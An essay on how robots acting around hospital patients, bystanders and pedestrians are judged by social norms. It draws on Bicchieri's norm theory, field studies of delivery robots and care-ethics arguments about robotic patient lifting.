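# Designing robots whose actions bystanders and communities can accept

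## The problem: a robot acts in front of other people

Most research on human-robot interaction (HRI) has taken place in laboratories, according to *The Forgotten in HRI* (2020), the outline of a research workshop. Robots now also work in hospitals, stations and streets, where they act in front of people who never asked for them. Those people judge whether a robot was helpful or rude, and whether it should have done what it did. Designers would like to predict these judgments while they can still change the robot.

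In an invented case, an elderly woman who cannot stand shares a hospital room with one other patient. A robot with two padded arms lifts her from her bed into a wheelchair while a nurse supervises, with a hand near the stop button. The woman's daughter is visiting and sits by the window. The other patient watches from bed. The lift goes well mechanically. The arms bear the woman's weight, nothing slips, and she reaches the chair without a bruise.

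The nurse may see a decent transfer that spared her own back. The daughter may mind that the robot slid its arms under her mother without warning. The other patient may notice mainly that nobody drew the curtain, and wonder whether it will be her turn tomorrow. Testing the strength of the robot's arms would not have predicted these reactions, and the onlookers may even disagree about whether it helped the woman up or grabbed her.

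*Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of how bystanders engage with robots in cities, mentions a food-delivery robot that drove under police tape and through an active crime scene. Someone filmed it, the video spread quickly, and the public worried about the technology's reliability, although the robot's wheels and motors were presumably working normally.

### What a social norm is

The open curtain breaks a social norm, and the term needs some care, because everyday speech applies it to almost any habit. A social norm is a rule of behaviour for a kind of situation that people follow partly because others in their group follow it and expect them to. The idea comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. In her account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets it out, a person prefers to follow the rule in situations of a given type on condition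 that she holds two beliefs about the relevant group:

- her empirical expectation: a sufficiently large part of the group follows the rule in such situations;
- her normative expectation: a sufficiently large part of the group expects her to follow it. In one version of this condition they also want her to comply and may punish her if she does not.

People differ over what counts as "sufficiently large", so a norm can survive a fair number of breaches.

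In this scheme, the nurse's situation is moving a half-dressed patient in a shared room, and the rule is to draw the curtain first. She draws it because her colleagues do, and because she believes that they and the patients think she ought to. If she forgets, a colleague gives her a disapproving look or the daughter complains at the desk. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) lists such informal sanctions: shaming, ridicule and ostracism for a breach, and praise and reputation for compliance. On a ward where nobody draws curtains or expects her to, the nurse might well stop, even if she privately thinks curtains are a good thing.

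Bicchieri also gives the idea a game-theoretic form. Suppose two nurses can each save time by skipping the curtain while relying on the other to keep up the ward's good name. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip and get the third-best of four outcomes, although they could both have had the second-best. A norm changes the payoffs so that skipping alone drops from the best outcome to the third-best, and complying together becomes the best. The new game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes from which nobody gains by departing alone: everybody draws the curtain, or nobody does. An engineer who knows only the task cannot deduce which of the two a particular ward has settled into, so somebody has to observe the ward.

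The same analysis explains why onlookers object. Bicchieri classes greetings such as bowing as conventions, and if a visitor holds out a hand in a country where everyone bows, only the visitor feels awkward. Breaking a norm harms other people. The curtain left open embarrasses the woman in the bed, and the other patient learns what to expect when her own turn comes.

When a robot lifts a hospital patient, laws, safety requirements and the patient's own preferences may all apply, but none of these are norms. A law may require the hospital to have its lifting equipment inspected. The state writes the law down and sets whom it binds and the penalty for breaking it, whereas norms are mostly unspoken and nobody can say when they began. A limit on how hard the robot's arms may press against the patient's ribs is a safety requirement. It depends on bone and skin, so it would hold even on a ward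 where nobody had any expectations about how patients should be lifted. If the patient likes to be on her left side when she is moved, that is a preference, and she would keep it even if she learned that every other patient liked the right.

Even a private belief about how everyone ought to behave is not a norm, and the two can differ widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1972 study in which all the landlords interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. In the same way, a ward could keep up a rule that hardly anyone on it cares about.

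Moral norms are harder to separate from social norms. Bicchieri concedes that a sharp line is debatable, but she treats moral norms as unconditional, meaning that they don't depend on what other people do. For example, "nobody here does it" is a reasonable excuse for leaving a curtain open, but not for hurting a patient.

A robot does not want to fit in or fear ridicule, so in Bicchieri's sense it does not follow a norm even when its movements match one. Only the onlookers have expectations, and it takes research to find out whether they hold a robot to the rule they would apply to a nurse.

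### Whose norms, and what kind of approval

The normative community of an action is the group whose shared norms apply to it and whose members feel entitled to approve or object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as a group's rules about what its various members may, must or must not do. The sense of entitlement matters as much as the rules, and Bicchieri notes that people feel their expectations of others are legitimate, almost a right to certain behaviour. Members of the community need not be present, since nurses everywhere have views on how to handle a patient. One person can also belong to several communities, so the nurse who approves of the lift as a professional might dislike it if the patient were her mother.

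A bystander is a person who is present when a robot acts but did not choose to use it. *The Forgotten in HRI* calls people who are near a robot without having sought an interaction with it "incidentally copresent persons", or InCoPs. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), writing about robots in public, list primary users, who are often customers, alongside passers-by, bystanders and copresent persons. In the hospital room, the patient in the second bed is clearly a bystander. The daughter is also a bystander, because she came to see her mother, not to use a robot, but she has far more at stake than a stranger on a pavement.

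Acceptance means that people tolerate, approve of or use a robot. A hospital can measure it, for instance by counting complaints or recording how often nurses fetch the robot when they could lift by hand. Acceptability means that the robot's action deserves approval, which is a matter for argument and can't be settled by counting. Patients may put up with a rough robot because the ward is short of staff and they would otherwise spend the day in bed, and a ward may reject a gentle robot because people dislike how it looks. Widespread approval is some evidence that an action is acceptable, but it is weak evidence where people have little choice, and weaker still where the norm behind the approval is a bad one.

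### What designers settle before anyone watches

By the time the daughter sits down at the window, the designers have fixed most of what she will see.

The designers chose the robot's task first. A robot that holds a person in its arms is subject to the ward's norms for touching people. If it only carried the sling and a nurse held the person, most of those norms would still apply only to the nurse. The robot's appearance may well affect what people expect of it too. A machine with a face and two arms looks like somebody doing a nurse's job, while a padded frame on a rail looks like equipment.

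Speed and grip each involve trade-offs that are easy to miss on a test bench. A slow lift can look careful, or it can leave the woman hanging in the air in front of the whole room. A firm grip is secure but may look like restraint. Designers also have to decide whether the robot announces the lift, in what tone, and how loudly, given that the other patient will hear anything it says about the woman's condition.

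A robot that asks for consent also has to wait for the answer, register it, and respond sensibly to a "no", to silence, or to a "yes" from a confused patient. Designers decide when the robot stops and hands over to the nurse, and whether she can take over when the patient is halfway up.

Some of this is easy to revise. Rewording the announcement takes only a small software change. A gentler grip may need wider pads, more sensors and different motors, all of which alter the weight and balance of the arms, and the engineers then have to repeat safety tests that the old arms had passed. Consent depends on hardware as well as software. If the woman says "stop" in mid-air, the arms must either hold her there or lower her safely, and that depends on brakes and joints. If the robot can only finish a lift once it has begun, she cannot withdraw her consent partway through, even if the robot asked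 for it beforehand.

The hospital also pays for the machine, for training staff, and for moving the beds apart to make room. It may take one nurse off the shift because the robot now does the lifting. If complaints then show that patients want a second person at the bedside, the nurse who could have been there is no longer on the rota.

Norms can also change within a robot's lifetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of gender-laden language, which nobody would have worried about using only a few years earlier. Even a good forecast made during design can therefore become outdated, which is a reason to keep the parts most exposed to changing norms, such as speech and timing, in adjustable software.

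### Norms inside the robot

Another approach is to give the machine norms of its own. The psychologist Bertram Malle and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz take this view. Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, argued that robots which work with people, look after them or help them must have moral competence, and they divided human moral competence into four components:

1. a system of norms, with the language and concepts needed to communicate about them;
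2. moral cognition and affect, that is, the thinking and feeling that go into moral judgement;
3. moral decision making and action;
4. moral communication.

In an interview published by Brown University (2014), Malle said that a morally competent person knows the norms of her community, guides her behaviour by them, notices when others break them, and has the words to discuss or justify a breach. A morally competent robot, he said, would need at least some of these capacities.

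On that plan, the lifting robot would store something like the curtain rule. If its cameras showed that the patient was half-dressed and in view of others, it would hold off and tell the nurse why. The robot can be much simpler if its engineers design with norms in mind. They learn about the curtain from the ward and make the arms wait until the nurse presses a button to confirm that she has drawn it, so the robot itself doesn't need to store the rule.

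The button is cruder because it does nothing in situations its designers didn't foresee, whereas a robot with a working system of norms might adapt from one ward to the next. But the button doesn't rely on the robot recognizing what it sees, so it can't fail because the robot mistakes a blanket for a nightgown. Moral competence in the software also wouldn't change how the robot's arms look. The two approaches are compatible, and both require someone to find out the ward's norms before anyone can store them in a robot or design around them.

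### Two claims about foresight

A team that wants to design acceptable robot behaviour for the lift before anyone complains relies on the claims that designers can anticipate how people will judge a robot's action and that they need norm experts to do so.

Bicchieri's account gives the first claim some support. If a norm rests on what members of a group believe about one another, a designer can try to learn it from them. But a robot lifting a patient is a new kind of event, and several norms might apply, such as protecting her privacy, talking to her first and not keeping her waiting. A 2010 experiment by Xiao and Bicchieri, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bears on such cases. One player, the investor, could pass a fixed sum of money to another, the trustee, who could keep it or send some back. When both began with equal amounts, reciprocity and equality were both reasons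 to send money back, and most trustees did. When the investor began with twice as much, reciprocity was still a reason to send money back but equality was a reason not to, and most trustees followed the principle that favoured them and sent nothing.

On a ward, a nurse with a sore back would judge the lift by its efficiency, while the patient in the next bed would judge it by whether the curtain was drawn. Still, the investors in the experiment correctly expected to get less back in the unequal game, so people's judgements remained predictable even where the norm was unclear. A money game is very different from a hospital, so this result does little more than make the first claim plausible.

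The second claim is that norm experts should do the predicting. These are people who know the norms of a setting, either from studying them, as sociologists, ethicists and lawyers do, or from living under them, as nurses and patients do. The philosopher Johanna Seibt has gone furthest in making such people part of the engineering. Her approach, which *Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On* describes as still under development, applies the methods and concepts of the humanities throughout a robot's design, development and placement.

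Experts would help designers, but designers need them only if engineers couldn't do as well by questioning patients and staff themselves. That depends largely on how well people can report the norms they live by. Bicchieri thinks that people mostly apply norms as default rules, without reflection. If she is right, a nurse who routinely draws the curtain may not think to mention it when an engineer asks her what the robot should do.

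## Who judges: users, bystanders and the wider community

An engineer who wants to learn a ward's norms has to decide whom to ask. "The user" is the obvious answer, but with the lifting robot it isn't even clear who that is. The nurse works the controls, the patient lies in the robot's arms, and the hospital paid for it. Several other people will judge the lift too, and they differ in what they know about it and what they stand to lose:

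- The patient is the person acted on. She feels the grip and the speed, she can't walk away, and she has the worst view of what the lift looks like.
- The nurse is the operator. She has to answer for any accident, which is a reason to judge the robot strictly, but it also saves her back.
- Her colleagues live with what the robot does to the ward's routine. Somebody has to fetch it and clean it, and to lift by hand on the days when it breaks down.
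- The daughter and the patient in the second bed are bystanders. They see the whole lift from outside, possibly without any explanation.
- People who watch a video afterwards see a few seconds of it, from wherever the person with the phone was standing.
- Some members of the community see nothing and still have a stake. They may lift patients for a living, pay for the hospital through their taxes, or expect to be lying in one of its beds in ten years' time.

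Staff who work alongside a robot are easy to overlook, because they neither buy it nor are carried by it. *Into the Wild* (2025), a paper on robots that people did not welcome, warns that a public deployment will probably fail without feedback from frontline workers. On a hospital ward, for example, nurses who dislike the robot can leave it in the store room.

### Splitting up the bystanders

Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues call bystanders InCoPs in *The Forgotten in HRI*. The term covers the daughter, the second patient and a porter who glances in through the door, although they have little in common. *Beyond the User* (Dobrosovestnova, Babel and Pelikan, 2025) maps people's positions more finely. Anna Dobrosovestnova gives her own version of the map in *Inconsequential Encounters* (2025), a dissertation on the Starship delivery robot, a knee-high, six-wheeled box that carries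 groceries and takeaway food along pavements.

She works with "subject positions", the roles that researchers and developers have in mind for people in relation to a technology, such as "user" or "hacker". Finding out what a particular person makes of such a role requires fieldwork. She sorts the positions into three "ecologies", each with its own places and relationships.

The people who provide or receive the delivery make up the service ecology, and they judge the same robot by unrelated standards. Customers care whether the food is still warm and whether the app works, while shop staff care how easy the robot is to load and how many robots they have to serve. A maintenance worker may mostly care that she can't reach the screws inside the shell.

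Most roles in the street life ecology existed before the robot. People walk, cycle or drive, alone or together, and some of them are at work. Others routinely give way to a mother with a pushchair. A robot has trouble recognizing most of this, and Dobrosovestnova once watched a Starship robot steer dangerously close to a pane of glass that two workers were carrying. The robot also creates new roles, such as the helper who pushes it out of the snow and the bully who kicks it.

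The public discourse ecology consists of the citizens, journalists, companies, policymakers and experts who argue about the robots, including some who have never encountered one.

Dobrosovestnova built the scheme for streets and campuses, not hospitals, but expects its general mechanisms to carry over, and mostly they seem to. A ward also has service staff, passers-by with their own business there, and a public that reads about it in the newspaper. But unlike a delivery robot, which carries food, a lifting robot carries the patient. Nobody on the street is in the patient's position, so anyone who applies the scheme to a hospital has to add the patient to it.

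### Accepting a robot one never chose

Researchers often measure acceptance with a version of the technology acceptance model, which goes back to Fred Davis's 1989 work. The model predicts whether a person will use a technology from her intention to use it, which depends on how useful and how easy to use she thinks it is.

Researchers still use the model. For *A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head* (2026), a team placed an android head named Kim in Stuttgart's tourist information office, building authority and city library for four or five days each, then asked visitors about it using a German translation of the model's second version. Using the model is reasonable for visitors who walked up to Kim with a question, but much less so for people waiting in the queue behind them.

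The patient in the second bed would struggle with such a questionnaire. She can't say whether the robot makes her task easier, because she has no task. Whether she intends to use it doesn't show whether she objects to it, since she may have no plans to use it and no objection to it, or be willing to use it herself and still be appalled by the open curtain. A customer who dislikes a product can refuse to buy it, which affects sales figures. The second patient has no such option, so usage figures could be excellent even on a ward full of bystanders who hate the robot.

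Abrams, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Theoretical and Empirical Reflection on Technology Acceptance Models* that models built on ease of use, usefulness and intention explain little about encounters with delivery robots, because people meet these robots on the street without any prior intention to use them. They proposed the concept of existence acceptance and explored a new model of acceptance in an online study with 185 participants. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space* (2026) describes existence acceptance as the passive approval of a robot's presence by someone who happens to share a space with it.

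An online study is an odd way to examine unplanned encounters with robots, because its participants have chosen to answer questions about them. Later researchers have applied the idea to robots in public spaces. Among the works that cite Abrams and colleagues, *Can you let me go?* (2024) examined how a delivery robot's spoken reply to physical bullying affects the existence acceptance, comfort and sense of safety of people nearby. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space* compares Germany with Japan, on the grounds that people accept robots more readily when the robots' behaviour fits their cultural norms.

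Dobrosovestnova, Vetter and Weiss (2024), in *Identity and Community Matter(s)*, interviewed 20 passers-by and vendors whose communities had Starship robots. Their two themes, identity and community, are missing from the older models, which focus on what an individual thinks and does. Dobrosovestnova's dissertation illustrates these themes with attitudes that people can hold without ever ordering a delivery. People widely regarded the robots as cute and as helpful to someone, and Estonians in particular took pride in them as a sign of technological progress.

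Existence acceptance is an improvement, but it has two weaknesses as a guide to designing a robot's actions. First, "passive approval" can mean that a person is glad the robot is there or merely that she has stopped noticing it, a difference that matters when something goes wrong. Second, it concerns the robot's presence, which isn't what the daughter objects to. She might be happy with a robot parked in the corner, or lifting somebody else, and still mind how it handled her mother. A hospital would have to ask about the particular action as well.

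### What passers-by do

Researchers can watch people instead of asking them. For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) recorded about 12 hours of video while following Starship robots through Milton Keynes and Northampton in England, and added a week of fieldwork in Tallinn. They looked closely at short stretches of the video, often only seconds long, to see how people adjusted to the robot moment to moment.

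Most people gave the robots little attention, yet did a lot to accommodate them. Two pedestrians walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamppost. A restaurant worker unloading a delivery pulled in his trolley and waited for the robot to pass before putting down a traffic cone. A window cleaner stopped working and made room, but the robot slowed down when a considerate person would have sped up. The cleaner said "hurry up" and gave it a small kick. Another pedestrian nearly walked into a robot that braked for no visible reason.

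Pelikan and colleagues describe this as people granting the robots passage. A company that counted only collisions and complaints would conclude that the robots get along well with the public, because it would miss the work people do to accommodate them. Pelikan and colleagues stress that accommodation does not imply acceptance. They also dislike the word "bystander", because it makes people sound idle, and they point out that the window cleaner is "incidental" only from the designer's point of view. He was already working there when the robot arrived. The word is still useful for distinguishing people who didn't choose the robot from those who did, as long as it isn't taken to imply idleness.

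Much the same happens indoors. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) recorded six hours of video of two cleaning-robot systems at a large European airport. The robots were technically proficient, but they disrupted the airport's social order because they couldn't adjust to people who were adjusting to them, recognise who was travelling together, or distinguish what different parts of the building were for. When a robot stopped suddenly, people nearby could stop too, unsure who should go first. The researchers looked for such problems to learn from them, so the study doesn't show how often they occur.

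Video also can't show why somebody walks on. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* investigated this on a university campus in Sydney. The researchers built a white box on wheels with an "on delivery" sign and steered it by remote control to a puddle full of leaves, where it stopped as if unsure. A pair of lenses then flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the obstacle and a request for help.

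Passers-by helped the robot 29 times in 15.5 hours, 17 of them in groups. The researchers' estimates of foot traffic imply that roughly 13,000 people went past, most of whom didn't notice the robot. The team interviewed 21 people who had looked at it and left. Nine hadn't realized that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine had understood that it was probably stuck, but five said it was somebody else's property, one thought it would be rude to touch it, and three felt that it needed someone qualified.

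These last answers suggest that bystanders' behaviour doesn't always show whether they approve. Several people who seemed indifferent were following an ordinary norm about other people's belongings. Likewise, the second patient on the ward may say nothing about the open curtain because she thinks it isn't her place to comment on someone else's care.

Of the 24 helpers the team interviewed, 13 reported a positive experience, and nine liked feeling that the robot depended on them. This is encouraging for designers who want robots to ask for help, but the helpers were self-selected. They also found it gratifying that the robot seemed to understand their advice, which it did only because two researchers were controlling it.

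Bystanders also judge the person using the robot, and users are aware of this. In *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment*, Blair, Gregory and Foster (2025) describe putting a talking robot head in a large working church in the United Kingdom for three days to survey departing visitors and answer questions about the building's history. One visitor, who happily talked to ChatGPT on a phone, didn't want to be seen using AI in public. Another was afraid that the robot's voice would disturb the quiet, and didn't want people to look. One group called the robot a sexist name after it ended their off-topic conversation, although people usually behave respectfully in a church.

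These field notes cover only a handful of people, so they show that such worries exist but not how common they are. If they are common, a patient's answer to "would you like the robot to lift you?" depends on who is in the room. She might decline in front of the second patient and accept once the nurse has drawn the curtain. A designer who surveyed each patient alone in an office would miss this.

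### Judgement at a distance

*Peek into the ‘White-Box’* reports that the robot that drove through a crime scene in September 2022 confused and surprised onlookers. A much larger audience judged it from a video. Nearly everyone knows what police tape means, so viewers needed no local knowledge to see that the robot had done something wrong. But they could not see why it hesitated at the tape before driving through, or whether a person had any part in the decision.

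Whom people blame depends partly on who they think is in control. Starship employs remote operators who can take over a robot in difficulty. Dobrosovestnova found that several passers-by in Tallinn did not know about these operators, while some online commentators believed that humans drove the robots all the time. Those passers-by would blame a strange act on the software, and those commentators would blame a careless employee. The police-tape video made people doubt the technology in general, not only the robot that made the mistake.

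Designers have good reason to consider what people say online, even though those people know so little. Each bystander sees one encounter, but when many people post theirs, the posts can reveal a pattern that none of them could have seen alone. Dobrosovestnova gives the example of disabled pedestrians, some of whom came into conflict with delivery robots on university campuses over who should give way. As their experiences spread online, individual annoyances became a public argument about people with reduced mobility.

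The argument also counts against relying on the public's willingness to make way. The pedestrians whom Pelikan and colleagues filmed stepped aside, twisted their bodies and squeezed past lampposts. A person in a wheelchair can't twist sideways, and a high kerb may leave her nowhere to go. A robot that works smoothly because everybody else adapts to it will therefore work badly for the people least able to adapt. Their difficulties would barely affect the results of a satisfaction survey of the whole street, because they are few and the others are content.

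Developers responded to these objections by working with disabled people on how the robots should behave. Dobrosovestnova remarks that such projects can also promote the company. They can still be useful, but their promotional value is a reason to check whether the robots changed. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) takes a similar approach in research, bringing together people with mobility disabilities and robot builders. It argues that a robot in public changes the behavior even of people who encounter it only incidentally, so its developers need to understand those people too.

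Some objections lead to changes without any study. *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*, by Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves, describes self-driving shuttle buses that kept blocking the road near a school while parents were dropping off their children. The parents honked, and the operators moved the start of the service to after the morning rush, without changing the buses themselves. This simple fix was possible because the objectors were present, numerous and loud.

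Other disputes have reached the authorities. Dobrosovestnova reports that Estonia amended its traffic law to deal with delivery robots, whereas Toronto banned them. People in San Francisco protested and took direct action against robotaxis, which Pelikan and colleagues treat as an extreme consequence of forgetting the people who have to accommodate the machines.

Public argument also leaves out people who have a great deal at stake. Dobrosovestnova mentions human couriers, who may lose work to the robots, and people without permanent housing, whose views on robots in public space hardly anyone has studied. Both groups spend more time on the street than most of the people who write about it, but they have little voice, so a designer who waits for complaints will hear from them late or never.

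### The patient and her daughter

Counting every judgement equally works badly when one group far outnumbers another, although it is simple and spares the designer from ranking people. If a clip of the lift reached a million viewers, the patient's own opinion would hardly affect the total. On a pavement, a thousand people who find a robot cute would outvote one wheelchair user whose path it blocks.

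Giving everyone's judgment equal weight doesn't work even when only two people disagree. Suppose a patient prefers to have a robot lift her out of bed. She hates being lifted in her nightgown by a nurse half her age, and the robot spares her that embarrassment because it has no opinion of her. Her daughter, watching from the window, finds it degrading to see her mother hoisted like freight. Counting their judgments equally gives a tie, which doesn't settle whether the robot or the nurse should lift her.

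The main reason to side with the mother is that the robot is lifting her. She feels its arms, and she will need lifting again tomorrow when her daughter has gone home. If she is capable of deciding, she can accept or refuse a nurse's help without her daughter's permission, and it's hard to see why her daughter should have a veto over the robot's help. Unlike her daughter, she also knows what it is like to be lifted by a nurse and by the robot.

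It is also unclear what the daughter means by "degrading". If she means that the lift humiliates her mother, then her mother's report that it doesn't is strong evidence against her. If she means that she can't bear to watch, her distress is real and deserves kindness, but she can wait in the corridor for two minutes, while her mother can't avoid the lift so easily.

Still, the daughter's view should count for something, mainly because it may be evidence about her mother. She has known her mother for decades, and may know that she always says yes to save other people trouble, or that she only likes the robot because the night nurse is rough. In either case the stated preference is a poor guide to what the patient wants, and the nurse should ask her again in private, with a gentle human lift as a real alternative. If the patient is too confused to decide, the daughter may have to speak for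 her. She would then need to work out what her mother would want and set aside her own dislike of the machine.

A more philosophical argument is that people can be degraded without feeling it. If two nurses made fun of a patient who was too deaf to hear them, they would be treating her badly even though she was content. So the mother's comfort doesn't prove that using the lift is respectful. This seems right, but we can say what the nurses are doing wrong, and the daughter needs to say what is wrong with the lift. "It swung her across the room with her nightgown open" would be enough, and the designers could act on it. "It's a machine" is a much weaker objection, because being handled by a machine is what her mother likes about the lift.

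The daughter's reaction can also affect her mother. If the daughter visits less because she can't stand the sight of the robot, her mother loses something that probably matters more to her than how she gets into a chair. But that loss is for the mother to weigh. Someone could tell her that the robot upsets her daughter, and she might then choose the nurse on visiting days.

On balance, the daughter's view gives the staff a reason to check her mother's preference and to improve the lift. If the check confirms the preference, they should move the mother the way she prefers. The second patient has a claim of her own about the curtain, since the lift takes place a few feet from her bed, but she has no comparable claim over who or what lifts her neighbour.

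This holds for a single lift. When the hospital decides whether robots should lift patients routinely, the daughter has a much stronger claim to be heard, because the decision affects people besides her mother and may one day affect her. *Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence* (2026), a study of robots in healthcare, reports similar views. Four of its participants stressed that hospitals shouldn't impose robots uniformly on all patients, and one suggested asking each patient whether she is comfortable with them. Five thought people should introduce the robot and explain it, which would take the ward a minute and could easily include visitors.

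Asking patients works only if the hospital can honour either answer. If it has cut the nurses who used to do the lifting, a patient who says no may have to stay in bed. On this point the daughter, who objects to the robot, may speak for that patient better than the mother, who likes it.

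## Lifting a patient: one movement, several actions

The patient who likes the robot and the daughter who finds it degrading are judging the same lift, but they would describe it differently. An action description is what an observer understands a movement to be, put into words. When the robot's arms go under the patient, an observer might think "moving a load", "helping her up", "handling her like cargo" or "grabbing her".

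To predict how people will judge the lift, a designer has to predict how they will describe it, because they apply different norms depending on the description. An onlooker who thinks the robot is moving a load will mostly care whether it drops the patient, while one who thinks it is helping her up will expect it to speak to her and wait until she is ready. Some descriptions, such as "handling her like cargo" and "grabbing her", already express a complaint.

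### The man at the pump

The standard example of one movement with many descriptions comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man pumps water into a house's supply to poison the people who live there. The same strokes of the handle count as moving his arm, pumping water, refilling the supply and poisoning the household. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) mentions other descriptions that might fit what he does, including "tapping out this rhythm" and "doing his job".

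Our opinion of the man depends on how much we have heard. In Philosophy Talk's *Philosopher of Action*, he seems helpful when we know only that he is putting water in a well, and villainous once we learn that the water is poisonous. We then learn that the people in the house are Nazis. The first description remains true throughout, because he was putting water in the well all along.

Anscombe wanted to understand intention. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* gives the example of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's plank. He intends to saw a plank but doesn't intend to saw Smith's, even though they are the same plank. We can find out which descriptions he has in mind by repeatedly asking him "Why?". In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, a man at a pump answers that he is moving his arm because he's pumping water, and pumping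 because he's replenishing the house's supply.

The people around the lifting robot have to explain its actions. The nurse can say that the arms are going under the patient to move her into the chair so that she can eat lunch at the table. The designers can say why the arms move at that speed. The patient in the second bed hears none of this and has to guess the purpose from what she sees.

Anscombe's point also bears on blame. When we hold somebody responsible for an action, God and the Good Life suggests asking whether they knew, or should have known, that a certain description fit it. Engineers who never thought of their robot's lift as grabbing didn't intend to build a robot that grabs people, but they may still be at fault if any nurse could have told them it would look that way.

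### Two accounts of lifting

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Aimee van Wynsberghe use action descriptions to decide which parts of care a robot may do. Their nature-of-activities approach comes from a debate about performance-enhancing technology and relies on two distinctions.

The first concerns the point of an activity. In a goal-directed activity, the main point is a result outside the activity, such as health in surgery or arrival in an everyday drive. In a practice-oriented activity, the main point is the activity itself or depends heavily on how people carry it out. People run round a track for the sake of running, and a written summary of a friend's news couldn't replace meeting her for a drink. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe accept that most activities have both kinds of point, as a job does.

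The other distinction is between coarse-grained descriptions, which take in a few large features of an activity, and fine-grained ones, which take in many. Children playing basketball in a courtyard are doing the same thing as professionals in an NBA final if the description is coarse, but they are arguably playing a different game once it includes the rules, the skill and the training.

In sport, a fine-grained description may reveal a purpose internal to the activity that we have reason to value. If a technology interferes with that purpose, we have a reason not to use it, though other reasons may outweigh this one. In surgery, the main purpose is to heal patients, so we have a reason to use a tool that heals them more reliably.

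They then give two accounts of lifting a patient. In the goal-directed account, lifting means safely raising her from the bed at a certain angle, speed and force, and setting her down in the wheelchair. In the practice-oriented account, she is vulnerable and has to learn to trust the carer, who has to earn that trust. The carer makes eye contact, talks to her and checks her neurological and physical condition. Their relationship has value in itself and also helps with later care, because a patient who trusts her carers is more likely to be honest about her symptoms and take her medication.

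In *Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, one nurse said that a robot that helped lift heavy patients would help prevent back pain. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, a critical care nurse said that anything involving physical contact should be left to nurses.

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe argue from the two accounts roughly as follows:

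1. Both describe the lift legitimately.
2. If lifting is transport, it calls for the safest and most efficient means, which may be a machine. If it is a moment of care, it calls for a responsive and attentive human being.
3. Since neither account is the uniquely correct one, a patient and her carers may disagree about the right way to lift her without either side being mistaken.
4. The patient should therefore decide for herself.

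They qualify the conclusion by noting that a nursing home has many residents and rules and can't grant every request. Neither a robot nor a human helper should lower a person over the side of a high balcony, even if she asks. Patients who want a human to lift them must still be able to get that help after the robots arrive.

The two descriptions alone do not justify the step from 3 to 4, so Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe also appeal to the patient's autonomy.

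Letting the patient choose the account also creates a problem. She may say that lifting is only transport for her and happily give up the conversation, but the nurse's look at her skin has medical value whether or not she cares about it. In the focus groups of *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, a nurse pointed out that if a robot turned a patient over, nobody would see a wound, and the robot couldn't report it. If the patient chooses the machine, ward staff have to find another time to check her skin.

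### The urine sample

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe also hold that people may delegate at least the goal-directed part of a care activity to a robot, as long as the robot doesn't take over a role or responsibility that belongs to the practice-oriented part.

Their example is a children's cancer ward, where a nurse collects urine to be tested for toxins from chemotherapy. These toxins can pass through the skin, and nurses often don't have time to put on protective clothing. The collection may also embarrass the patient. As with lifting, the visit gives the child a brief moment with a carer, but here that contact is physically separate from the task, so the nurse can be attentive to the child without personally taking the sample from the toilet.

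So van Wynsberghe proposed a robot, the "wee-bot", to do only that part. It goes to the child's room and waits for the nurse to confirm that she is there. Then it enters the bathroom, takes the sample from the toilet or waste bin without touching the child, and returns to the nurse. She sends the sample to the laboratory, or has the robot analyse it and pass the results to the cancer specialist. The design keeps the nurse present and responsible for the test. The wee-bot is hypothetical, so nobody knows whether children would find it less embarrassing or just strange.

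In this case a robot may serve a patient's dignity better than a person could. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe argue from embarrassment and the danger to nurses without explicitly appealing to dignity, but being spared an embarrassing procedure is plausibly part of dignity. When discussing lifting, they cite Amanda Sharkey's argument that robots can enhance old people's dignity because they don't become rude from tiredness or overwork. Sharkey adds that robots can't offer real compassion, but this matters less when the task is emptying a container in an empty bathroom.

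Lifting is harder to divide, as Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe acknowledge. A nurse lifting a patient uses the same hands to support the patient's weight, steady her and feel her tense up. Hornecker, Bischof and colleagues (2020), in *The Interactive Enactment of Care Technologies*, studied lifting devices in use and found that what the devices did could not be separated from how caregivers interacted with the patient. A ward could still give a robot the tasks before and after the lift, such as fetching the wheelchair or setting the bed to the right height. To delegate the lift itself, the ward would need a machine that takes the weight and leaves the nurse free to do the rest.

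### Four elements of good care

Van Wynsberghe has a more detailed way of checking what a machine does to the rest. She calls her method care-centred value-sensitive design, and introduced it in van Wynsberghe (2012), *Designing Robots for Care*. It builds the values of a care practice into a robot during design. She takes those values from the care ethicist Joan Tronto, who divided care into four stages and matched each with a moral element. As van Wynsberghe (2016), in *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, lays them out, they are:

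- attentiveness, which belongs to recognizing that somebody needs care;
- responsibility, which belongs to taking on the job of meeting the need;
- competence, which belongs to the physical work;
- reciprocity, which belongs to finding out how well the care met the need.

A nurse notices that a patient has been lying in one position all morning, decides to get her up, lifts her into a chair without hurting her, and asks whether it is comfortable. The patient may answer that her hip aches. Van Wynsberghe stresses reciprocity because patients' needs differ and change from hour to hour, so the patient has to take an active part in her own care.

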